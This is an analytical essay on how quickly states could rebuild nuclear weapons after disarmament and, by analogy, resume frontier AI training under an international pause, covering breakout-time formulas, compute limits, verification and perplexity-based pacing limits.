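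Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, rejected Schell's central claim. He wrote that factories cannot deter other factories from producing, because only their products deter. He expected countries to worry constantly that their rivals had learned to rebuild faster. He also feared that an aggressor could seize a city or a province before its victim had rebuilt. After rebuilding, the victim would have to threaten nuclear war to get back just one city or province, and the aggressor might reasonably doubt that it would carry out the threat. Some of the weapons-laboratory experts Ford interviewed similarly worried that an attacker would plan a war short enough to end before the victim finished rebuilding.

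Perkovich and Acton point out that a government might start rebuilding during a crisis only to show resolve, without wanting weapons, and that a capable adversary might then race to catch up. They report that the British defence expert Michael Quinlan thought a world in which a few states had modest arsenals would be more stable in the long run than a world of virtual arsenals.

*Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) replies that Schelling overrated the power of nuclear weapons. If they are less useful than he thought, governments in a crisis would have less reason to rush to rebuild them. Mack's *Nuclear 'breakout'* accepts that the risks are real but says they are exaggerated, and argues that governments should weigh them against the risk of keeping large arsenals indefinitely. This is a fair demand, and Schelling only partly meets it. He cites more than 63 years without nuclear use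 as grounds for keeping a smaller version of the present system, but does not estimate the chance that the record would continue.

### How long the lead would last

A simple calculation shows when a race would leave one side dangerously ahead. Suppose that a state breaks the ban and that its rival starts rebuilding as soon as it finds out. Let B be the violator's rebuilding time, R the rival's, and D the detection delay. The violator finishes after B months. The rival starts after D months and finishes after D + R. The violator's lead is therefore

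L = D + R − B.

If L is negative, the rival finishes first. This is the earlier test of warning time, with rebuilding as the response.

If both states need six months to rebuild and the rival learns of the violation after one month, the lead is 1 + 6 − 6 = 1 month. If the rival needs twelve months, the lead is seven months. The table shows other cases, in months. For a state that has hidden finished warheads, time is counted from when it reveals them.

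| Case | B | R | D | Warning before the violator's first weapon | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Both slow | 24 | 24 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| Rival slower | 6 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Violator slowed by secrecy | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both slow, late discovery | 24 | 24 | 23 | 1 | 23 |
| Hidden warheads, fast rival | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Hidden warheads, slow rival | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

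Lengthening both rebuilding times from six months to two years leaves the violator's lead at one month if the rival still discovers the violation promptly, but increases the warning from five months to 23. Longer rebuilding times therefore calm a crisis in one respect, because other governments would have much longer to negotiate, impose sanctions or use conventional force before anyone had a weapon.

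Longer rebuilding times also give a violator that avoids discovery a longer lead. If nobody notices a two-year programme until its last month, the violator gains a lead of 23 months, compared with five months for a six-month programme discovered equally late. If the violator has hidden warheads, its lead is the rival's rebuilding time, which Fetter and Oelrich estimate at six months to two years. Their two aims therefore conflict, because the harder they make it for law-abiding states to rebuild, the longer a successful cheat would keep its advantage.

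Secrecy slows a violator down, which supports the case for abolition. A violator that has to hide its work cannot recall thousands of staff or reopen a large plant, while a rival responding to it can do both openly. If secrecy doubles the violator's rebuilding time from six months to twelve, a rival that needs six months can discover the programme half a year after it starts and still finish at the same time.

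False alarms are harder to deal with. A government that receives an ambiguous report may want to investigate before it reacts, as Fetter hoped it would. But if the report is true, each month spent checking adds a month to the violator's lead, whether rebuilding takes six months or six years. Long rebuilding times therefore do not by themselves remove the pressure to start rebuilding at once. A longer warning can still make the delay easier to accept, because it leaves more time to stop the violator by other means.

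In the formula, a difference between the two rebuilding times matters as much as a detection delay (D) of the same length. Inspectors who cut D from one month to two weeks would shorten the lead by about two weeks, while cutting a slow rival's rebuilding time from twelve months to six would shorten it by six months. Equal rebuilding times may therefore matter more than long ones. The planners of 1946 seem to have understood this when they proposed spreading the plants among countries. A seizure would have been obvious at once, so D would have been close to zero, and with equal rebuilding times the lead would have been too.

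Equal rebuilding times would be hard to arrange and harder to confirm. In the illustrative schedule for a state that keeps its material in bulk, a first warhead takes 6 to 17 months. If two such states are rivals and the detection delay is one month, the state that starts first could finish anywhere from 10 months behind its rival (1 + 6 − 17) to 12 months ahead (1 + 17 − 6). Each government would know its own position better than its rival's. Cautious officials on both sides would plan for being 12 months behind, so two well-matched states could both believe they were losing.

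Schelling wanted governments to describe their potential with a schedule of how many weapons each could have by when. Perkovich and Acton similarly proposed that the nuclear powers have their weapons establishments work out which rebuilding capabilities would make them most secure and which they could tolerate in each other. Michael O'Hanlon's outline (Brookings, 2012) called for clear rules on when major powers might rearm after a violation. Such rules would reduce the time a government spends deliberating, which has the same effect as a shorter R. They could also give a government that wanted to rearm a legal pretext.

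If a violator has several rivals, its monopoly ends when the fastest one rebuilds. One quick and trustworthy state could therefore protect many slow ones. Sidney Drell, a physicist who had advised the US government, and his colleague Raymond Jeanloz thought that countries unable to build weapons could rely on alliances with former nuclear powers. Waltz expected deterrence based on unbuilt weapons to "find no credit abroad", since allies had doubted American promises even when thousands of warheads backed them. Another difficulty is that the fastest rebuilder would have the best chance of succeeding as a violator.

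### Attacks on the plants

The formula treats R as fixed, but a violator with the first few weapons could lengthen it. Schelling thought the first state to finish might use its weapons to wreck its enemy's ability to rebuild while it kept building more. It might instead threaten to do so unless the enemy let in inspectors to find and shut down its programme, or it might attack the enemy's leadership and demand surrender. He allowed for one peaceful outcome, an emergency agreement for all sides to build small arsenals under inspection.

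If both states need six months to rebuild nuclear weapons and the violator is one month ahead, it can use that month to destroy plants that its rival would need a year to replace. Its lead then grows to about thirteen months, and it can attack again before the year is over. A small lead may thus become a lasting monopoly. Vulnerable plants make even well-matched states dangerous to each other, because the first to finish gains far more than the few weeks it was ahead.

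Perkovich and Acton note that an advanced military power could attack another state's rebuilding complex with conventional weapons, so a violator might not need nuclear ones. To protect against such an attack, Schell proposed dispersing the production facilities if rearmament began. But he also wanted intrusive inspections to make sure nobody was using the facilities, and the inspectors' reports would reveal their locations. An enemy could then strike before the dispersal started.

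Conventional attacks can also set back the violator. American estimates of Iran's time to a weapon rose by about six months after the strikes of June 2025. If a rival's strikes delayed the violator in the example by as much, B would rise from six months to twelve, and the violator would go from one month ahead to five months behind. This helps the case for enforcement, but the advantage goes to whoever strikes first, and a government that wrongly believed its rival had started rebuilding would have the same reason to bomb as one that was right.

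Mazarr replied that states would be highly unlikely to adopt doctrines that called for launching weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford doubts that stated doctrines would hold. He argues that unless the loser's plants were invulnerable, the winner would have a powerful reason to strike while it still could. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command and control, argued instead that the first forces to return to alert would stabilize the later stages of the crisis. Ford thinks this concedes the argument, because it implies that ready weapons are more stable than the absence of weapons. His objection is sound but incomplete. Blair's point also depends on both sides having some forces ready, so it does not apply to the dangerous period when only one side does.

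### How many weapons would matter

A one-month lead sounds alarming if a violator could dictate terms with a single weapon, but much less so if it would need several dozen to a hundred, the threshold Fetter and Oelrich set. A violator with a lead of L months could have 1 + r × L warheads when its rival finishes a first one, where r is the violator's monthly production rate after its own first warhead. The table uses the illustrative rates from the earlier schedule.

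| Lead | Violator with material in bulk (1–4 a month) | Violator with stored pits (5–10 a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2–5 warheads | 6–11 warheads |
| 7 months | 8–29 warheads | 36–71 warheads |
| 12 months | 13–49 warheads | 61–121 warheads |

On these figures, a one-month lead falls well short of their threshold in either column, and a seven-month lead would reach it only if the violator had kept its pits. The length of the lead therefore matters less than what the treaty lets states keep, because slow production protects everyone for much of the time a rival needs to catch up.

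Fetter and Oelrich support their threshold with a database of international crises. It lists 51 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons and at least one side was dissatisfied with the outcome. The nuclear side was satisfied in 39 of them, but Fetter and Oelrich found no case in which the weapons clearly had a significant influence on the outcome. They argue that the nuclear power's overwhelming conventional superiority explains all but one of the 39 successes, including the Soviet suppression of uprisings in eastern Europe and Britain's war with Argentina over the Falklands.

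Supporters of abolition give more weight to the wars in which nuclear weapons did not help their owners. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and American nuclear weapons did not stop China from entering the Korean War. Supporters conclude that a violator with a handful of warheads could hardly expect to dominate the world when thousands did so little for their owners.

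This evidence has several limitations, some of which Fetter and Oelrich point out. They considered only crises that happened, so they could not count any that nuclear weapons had prevented. They acknowledge that a violation of a ban would differ from past confrontations. The database records satisfaction, which is an imperfect measure of success. They also note that the database leaves out the Iran hostage crisis, although they list that crisis among the failures.

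The exception among the successes, the Berlin crisis of 1948, is more awkward for their argument. The United States prevailed without clear conventional superiority, though Fetter and Oelrich add that the Soviet Union had many other reasons to avoid a war so soon after 1945. No other country had nuclear weapons then, so the United States was in the position that a violator would occupy in a disarmed world. In nearly all the later crises, at least two countries had them, and a government thinking of using them against a weaker opponent had to consider how another nuclear power would react.

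Schelling drew a different lesson from much the same history. He counted about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, and he attributed this to a powerful taboo against their use. If the taboo explains why the weapons achieved so little, that history is a poor guide to what a violator could achieve, because a government that had just broken a universal ban might be less inclined to respect the taboo.

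The threshold also depends on the number of targets. If five rivals each have four essential sites, and the violator allows two warheads per site in case one fails, it would need 40, which is within Fetter and Oelrich's range. But most nuclear powers have concentrated their assembly work at very few sites, and against a single rival with two sites the violator would need four warheads. Several dozen is a reasonable estimate for a violator facing the whole world, but probably too high for one that fears a single neighbour.

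Other writers have set the threshold much lower or refused to set one. Fetter himself had earlier written that nobody could say in general whether one weapon or a hundred would be a significant violation, or whether a day or a year would be timely warning. The answer would depend on relations between the major powers and on what protection states had against cheating. Ford argues that any nuclear weapon is militarily significant once all others are gone. Kahn preferred arsenals that were not extremely small because a state with several hundred warheads can ignore the discovery of ten hidden ones, while a state with none cannot.

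A threshold of several dozen warheads offers the least reassurance when a state has hidden weapons from the start. Its production rate is then irrelevant, because it already has the warheads it kept, and a large nuclear power might have kept hundreds. Fetter and Oelrich reply that a hidden arsenal is useless for coercion until its owner reveals it, and that revealing it would bring sanctions, collective military action and rebuilding by other states. They also doubt that the major powers would disarm unless they already thought that wars in which nuclear weapons might be useful were extremely unlikely.

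### Readiness as an obstacle to disarmament

Some supporters of disarmament oppose weaponless deterrence even if it would work as planned. In a reply published in Perkovich and Acton's volume, Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control, called virtual arsenals a bad idea if they were the intended end of disarmament. He argued that governments that stay ready to rebuild have to keep treating war between them as possible. Each would suspect that the others were slightly closer to usable weapons and would tighten its own preparations. He thought the risk of a first strike might become greater than it ever was during the Cold War.

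Müller also objected that states would need a permanent staff of "arsenal-keepers" to maintain their readiness. He expected this group to demand more resources and probably to favour a return to real weapons, based on how existing nuclear complexes behave. The American experience with lost skills suggests the opposite danger, that governments would neglect the work until the capability decayed. Both could happen in different countries, making their rebuilding times increasingly unequal.

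He would accept virtual arsenals as a temporary stage if governments agreed in advance how to dismantle them. His larger point is that disarming would change the states that took part. By the time they reached the last few weapons, after a generation or more of growing cooperation, the fears that make rebuilding plans seem necessary might have gone. This is possible, but it doesn't much help a government that must decide whether to give up its last weapons while some of those fears remain.

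Perkovich and Acton observe that many states without nuclear weapons want disarmament partly to reduce the power of the United States, Russia or China to intervene abroad. If those three countries could rebuild their weapons within weeks, they would keep some of that power, and states without nuclear weapons would probably regard this as the old inequality in a new form.

Governments are now further from having to settle questions about rebuilding weapons than they were in 2009. In *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) judge that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel feel too threatened to consider disarming. They recommend stabilizing deterrence first and pursuing abolition later. They quote the former US senator Sam Nunn, who said that a disarmament plan must still address, among other questions, the rebuilding of weapons in a crisis.

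### What each side needs the number to be

Weaponless deterrence requires states to be able to rebuild quickly and in nearly the same time, with facilities that are secure from attack. Schell's scheme calls for rebuilding in weeks, but in the illustrative schedule even a state with stored pits takes months. To rebuild faster, governments would have to keep plants running and components in storage. The theory therefore works best for states that have disarmed least, and it would put Müller's arsenal-keepers in charge of those plants and components.

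Schelling's argument about crises also depends on very short rebuilding times. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, far less time than even a state with stored pits would need to build a warhead. A state could still start rebuilding during such a crisis and make it worse, but it could not finish in time to threaten anyone unless it had kept nearly complete weapons. His argument about major war is much stronger, because wars can last for years. The Second World War lasted six years, longer than almost every estimate of the time needed to build a first warhead. Lengthening rebuilding time from six months to two years would keep nuclear weapons out of most crises, but states could still build them during a long war.

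Fetter and Oelrich's argument depends on rivals finishing their first warheads before a violator has several dozen. This looks achievable if both sides hold only bulk material. Even a violator at the fast end of the schedule would need 18 months to build fifty warheads. A rival at the slow end, starting a month late, would also have its first after 18 months. In most other combinations, the rival would have its first well before the violator had fifty. The rival would still have to protect its plants until then. The comparison applies only if the violator starts with no warheads, so inspectors would have to be confident that no state had hidden dozens of them.

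Those who want disarmament to be as irreversible as possible need rebuilding to take every state a long time. Fetter mentions a proposal to ban all nuclear activities, civilian and military, so that rebuilding would take as long as possible. Such a ban would give the longest warning of an open attempt to rebuild, but it would also depend most heavily on the honesty of the original declarations. If one state had secretly kept thirty warheads and the others were two years from building their first, none of them could respond with nuclear weapons for two years.

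## Measuring how fast AI training could resume: computing power

Several groups have drafted agreements under which the United States, China and other countries would stop training more powerful AI models. If one country broke such an agreement, the others would want to know how soon it could finish a frontier training run, the computation that produces a model at or near the current limit of capability. Part of the answer comes from dividing the amount of arithmetic the run needs by the amount the country's chips can do each day, much like the calculation for centrifuges.

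### Where an AI clock starts and stops

The time could be counted from the government's decision, the first use of chips for a forbidden run, or formal notice of withdrawal. The easiest end point to calculate is the completion of a run of a stated size, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Finishing a run is comparable to obtaining the material for a weapon. It doesn't establish what the new model can do, which depends on methods and staff as well as chips. The detection delay D runs from the first forbidden use of the chips until other governments learn of it, so the warning time is again B − D.

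The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines breakout time as the time between a group's first attempt to create such a system and its success. Nobody can calculate that time, because nobody knows how much computing it would take. The draft therefore limits the computing used in a training run, which inspectors can count. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP.

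*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, borrows its method from the Iran deal. It proposes limiting models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The post treats one year of real warning as enough and adds the rest because the estimate could be badly wrong.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) measures how long a rival would need to catch up with a country that has paused. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how much notice a state should give before it withdraws.

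Other work deals mainly with limits and inspection. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out an early draft of a worldwide moratorium, partly modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limits on new training runs that range from a mild slowdown to a full stop. War on the Rocks describes a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare large runs in advance so that neither is surprised. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues from the nuclear record that states must be able to catch violators quickly and reliably.

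None of these proposals includes a schedule for different end states like the one for disarmed nuclear powers. The schedule below is illustrative, except for the published figures it uses.

### Calculating the training time

If C is the size of the run in FLOP, N the number of chips and f the FLOP that each chip sustains per second, the training time is

T = C / (N × f).

A training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros) takes about 145 days on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4×10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Together the chips do 4×10¹⁹ FLOP a second, so they finish in 12.5 million seconds. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about four years.

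Inspectors would need to know N and f. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of a developer's computing resources among the claims a verification system might have to check.

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can do at most 9.9×10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a sustained rate of 4×10¹⁴ is about 40% of its peak. Scher and colleagues assume 50% of peak and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs twice as fast on the chip. These assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic, give about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cut the 145 days to 58.

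The number of chips varies far more than their efficiency. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continues, the largest site will have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2026. The world's total stock passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

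| H100-equivalents | Where that many chips could be found | Time for 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A small data centre | 4 years |
| 100,000 | The largest site in September 2024 | 145 days |
| 300,000 | The largest site in June 2025 | 48 days |
| 1.5 million | The largest site in December 2026, if the trend held | 10 days |
| 15 million | The whole world in January 2026 | 23 hours |

The choice of end point matters as much as the number of chips. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, as near the state of the art in August 2025. A run of that size would take 100,000 chips less than a day. Two analysts who agree on a country's chips could therefore produce time estimates that differ by a factor of more than 150 if one timed a run like DeepSeek-V3's and the other a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

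### Why civilian AI services resemble civilian enrichment

A pause on training would probably leave existing AI services running. Companies need large numbers of chips to run them, and they can use many of the same chips to train new models. Civilian enrichment poses the same problem, because in both cases the permitted work needs far more capacity than a violation does. The world's AI chips could in principle complete a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 23 hours, while a large commercial enrichment plant could enrich enough uranium for one weapon in nine hours.

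Neither figure is a forecast, because the chips belong to many owners at many sites, and training needs much faster connections between chips than answering requests does, at least with the methods of 2025. A treaty could use that difference by having chips connected with slow cables, as Scher and colleagues suggest, so that they can run existing models but can't effectively train new ones. A violator would then have to replace the cables, which the calculated time doesn't include.

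As in the Iran deal, negotiators could choose a minimum time and work out the limits from it. For a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP to take at least a year, a state could have no more than about 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 16,000 at the faster rate that Scher and colleagues assume. The limits fall to about 13,000 and 5,000 if the run must take at least three years, the longer of the two targets in *AI breakout time*. The highest of these limits, 40,000, is less than 0.3% of the world's stock in January 2026.

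To give a year's warning, a limit on chips would therefore have to end most civilian AI services in the countries that accepted it. Iran's deal was easier in this respect, because 5,000 centrifuges were far too few to fuel a power reactor and Iran gave up no working industry.

Scher and colleagues chose to let AI chips keep running under inspection. They accept that critics may find the resulting breakout time too short, but do not think a longer one would clearly justify shutting off all AI chips. Their plan therefore depends mainly on detecting violations and responding to them quickly.

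### Four end states

Like a disarmed nuclear power, a state that has stopped frontier training could have given up very little or almost everything.

**Chips running other work.** These chips are already installed, so the state only has to stop the other work and replace any slow cables the treaty required.

**Chips under seal.** The draft treaty would require countries to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. A government could break the seals and switch the chips back on, as North Korea did when it unsealed and restarted its frozen plutonium plant. If the chips were in separate storage, the government would also have to move them back. The draft gives countries 120 days to locate scattered clusters and gather them at declared sites, which suggests moving them back could take a few months.

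Unlike plutonium, chips lose value in storage. Holding unwanted chips until they are obsolete, as Baker suggests, would put a violator behind rivals with newer chips. It would not make a training run of a given size take longer, because an old chip that still works does as many operations per second as it did when new.

If a state has destroyed its AI chips but chip factories are still open, it has to buy or make new chips. If it also demolished its data centres, it has to build new ones. Finke, citing Epoch AI, reports that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build for a site drawing a gigawatt is 12 months.

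Chip production would hardly delay a state that could buy chips freely. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate of growth, a year's output at the current pace is about nine-tenths of all the capacity made so far, or roughly 14 million H100-equivalents a year at the start of 2026. At that pace, factories would make the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in about three days.

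But few states control such factories. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for them. China is developing its own supply chain. If every country's chips were destroyed, rivals would therefore take very different amounts of time to rebuild, and a race is most dangerous when those times differ widely.

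**Factories closed too.** Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world had decommissioned both its chips and the supply chain behind them. This is a judgement, but the machines involved make a long delay plausible. According to *AI breakout time*, ASML makes only about 60 of its most advanced machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on a German company for optics that nobody else can make. Still, a country with unlimited money and engineers who had run such factories before might need less than a decade. The estimate also assumes that nobody had hidden any machines.

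The table gives illustrative times in months for a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. Its third column assumes that the state also demolished its data centres and can buy chips while it builds new data centres.

| | Running other work | Under seal | Chips destroyed | Factories closed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the chips ready | 0–1 | 0–4 | 4–12 | 120 or more |
| Train the model | 2–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 |
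| **Total** | **2–6** | **2–9** | **6–17** | **more than 120** |

Sealing the chips adds little time before training could resume, and none if they stay in their racks. Destroying them adds several months, and closing the factories adds years. *AI breakout time* sets a target of two to three years, which only the last column is sure to meet.

The times in the first two columns could also be much too long. A state with 1.5 million chips at one site would need about ten days for the training instead of two to five months. A state that had destroyed its chips would gain less from a larger cluster, because it would have to build a larger site first.

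Some measures would delay a violator without destroying anything. Scher and colleagues mention moving key facilities to third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the agreement. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Such controls would have to withstand attack by a capable state. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop. Replacing or converting existing chips would take longer.

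### Finding a forbidden run

The draft treaty provides for continuous monitoring of declared data centres, with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the state openly resumed training at one of them, other governments might know within days. If they found out after a week, they would have about four and a half months before a 145-day training run finished, but only about three days before a ten-day run did.

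Resolving ambiguous evidence would take up some of that time. Under the draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Five days is a small part of a 145-day training run but half of a ten-day one. Scher and colleagues made this timetable shorter than the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and say it may have to be shorter still.

Hidden clusters would be harder to find. *Is a pause enforceable* estimates that outsiders could probably detect clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody actively conceals them. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

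Whether a threshold of 10,000 chips is low enough depends on the size of the training run the treaty forbids. A hidden cluster just below that threshold would need about four years to reach 5×10²⁶ FLOP, giving inspectors and informants plenty of time to find it. But it could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Even 100 chips could pass that limit in about four months at the rate Scher and colleagues assume.

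This is why the draft requires monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach the 10²² limit in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The arithmetic is sound, but the rule requires inspectors to find clusters hundreds of times smaller than those they could probably detect from outside. A government would have a good chance of hiding a few hundred chips.

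Baker suggests tracking advanced chips the way inspectors account for nuclear material. Every chip would have a unique identifier, and inspectors would choose identifiers at random and ask to see the chips. They would also watch chip factories for undeclared shipments. These checks could show that declared chips were still where they should be, but nuclear inspectors have had more trouble with undeclared sites. Baker looked at four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the 1991 war. The time it took to detect a hidden AI cluster would probably also depend more on spies and informants than on routine inspection.

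A state could also leave the agreement openly. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the state would have to hand over or disable its larger clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Finke recommends only four months. His typical case is a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project took about four months, so he reasons that members need to be free to respond within that time. A shorter notice period helps members keep up with an outsider but gives them less warning when one of them leaves. Either period protects the remaining members only if the departing state waits until it ends to start training. A state that began training on the day it gave notice could finish a 145-day run more than seven months before a 12-month notice period ended.

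### Growth in chips during a pause

Breakout time can shrink during a pause even if nobody cheats. If companies keep adding chips for permitted services, a state that resumes training later can finish the same run in less time. Suppose its available chips double every nine months. Epoch AI finds that worldwide additions have grown at this rate. A run that would take 145 days at the start of the pause would then take 72 after nine months and 23 after two years. A disarmed state's enrichment industry might also grow, but far more slowly.

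Gan modeled this effect in a scenario where a leading country pauses while a rival six months behind secretly continues. The rival needs 12 months from the start of the pause to reach the leader's frozen level, because copying the leader provides most of its initial progress and helps less as the gap closes. If both countries pause and the rival starts cheating later, it needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

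These catch-up times fall more slowly than the training time for a single run. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows 16-fold in two years, while the catch-up time only halves. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of a country's own research, and that more chips don't speed up copying. The division is therefore a poor guide to how fast a country's whole AI programme could advance.

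The leader keeps its lead only if the detection delay plus the time to restart its own programme is shorter than the rival's catch-up time. This is the earlier comparison of B − D with R. Suppose the rival starts cheating a year into the pause and the leader finds out ten months later. A ten-month delay would have been short enough at the start of the pause, when catching up took 12 months, but in this case the rival has already been ahead for more than a month when the leader finds out.

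Gan also asks how long such an agreement would remain worthwhile for both countries. At the start, a 32% chance of detecting cheating in time is enough to make it unattractive. A rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so an agreement that meets this threshold could still give very little warning. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster and the agreement costs more to monitor. In the main example, the cost exceeds the benefit after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart. Gan compares this with a published plan for a five-year pause.

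Those dates are not predictions. The 12-month catch-up time comes from a scenario, and Gan says no evidence guides the model's values for survival and control. Gan also counts being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in the same model a leader that waits out the full three-year pause still reaches the most advanced AI first. But the direction of the result depends only on chips continuing to accumulate. They may accumulate more slowly than Gan assumes, since Epoch AI's figures suggest a doubling every nine months.

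The draft treaty would let its governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing old chips to be replaced and permitted uses to expand modestly. If the cap only allowed worn-out chips to be replaced, a forbidden training run of a given size would take as long in the tenth year of a pause as in the first. But demand for permitted AI services could keep growing, and companies would press the council to raise the cap.

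## Measuring how fast AI training could resume: models, methods and staff

Dividing the arithmetic needed for training by the speed of the chips gives the right time only if the state trains its new model from scratch, uses the methods it had when it stopped, and still employs people who can keep 100,000 chips working together for months. A saved copy of an old model could cut the time to hours, and better methods could cut it from months to weeks. A team that had lost its skills could take far longer than this estimate. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as having rebuilt.

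### An end point for AI

An estimate of how fast a state could rebuild nuclear weapons can end when the state has 8 kg of plutonium, because physicists know roughly what that much plutonium can do. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent figure for AI. FLOP measure how much computation a training run uses, and the same amount of computation produces a better model each year.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should compare their models by another measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. As a language model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln(p) over the passage, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A lower perplexity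 means better predictions.

OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and reports that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the later models about 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability reaches about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

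Pachocki wants companies to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive and president endorsed the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

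OpenAI's rival Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. Epoch AI's public index gives o1 nearly the same score as Anthropic's does, and by its estimate the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Reinforcement learning therefore added about a year of progress that the loss did not show.

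A loss limit could stop a weaker model while allowing a stronger one. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in the Chinese news article *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also objects that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on the early stage of training would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

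Ivanov illustrates the objection about gaming in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* with a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, though it could be as capable as any other model. Inspectors would notice something so crude, but they might miss subtler versions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise the same problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but would still accept a perplexity limit as one part of a wider set of rules.

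Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300, the one that divides it into 300 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the one that divides it into 400 has a loss of 0.75. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Each company also tests on its own code, so inspectors would need their own passage, kept secret from the companies, and permission to run every company's model on it.

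Ivanov used 19 downloadable models to estimate how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. At a fixed loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year that the best downloadable models gained overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

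The estimate also depends on how progress is measured. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR. A state that resumed training from a loss of 0.76 would reach an agreed limit of 0.70 in 2.7 years at the slower rate and in less than five months at the faster one. Indexes of overall capability show no such acceleration. METR's hypothesis for this mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

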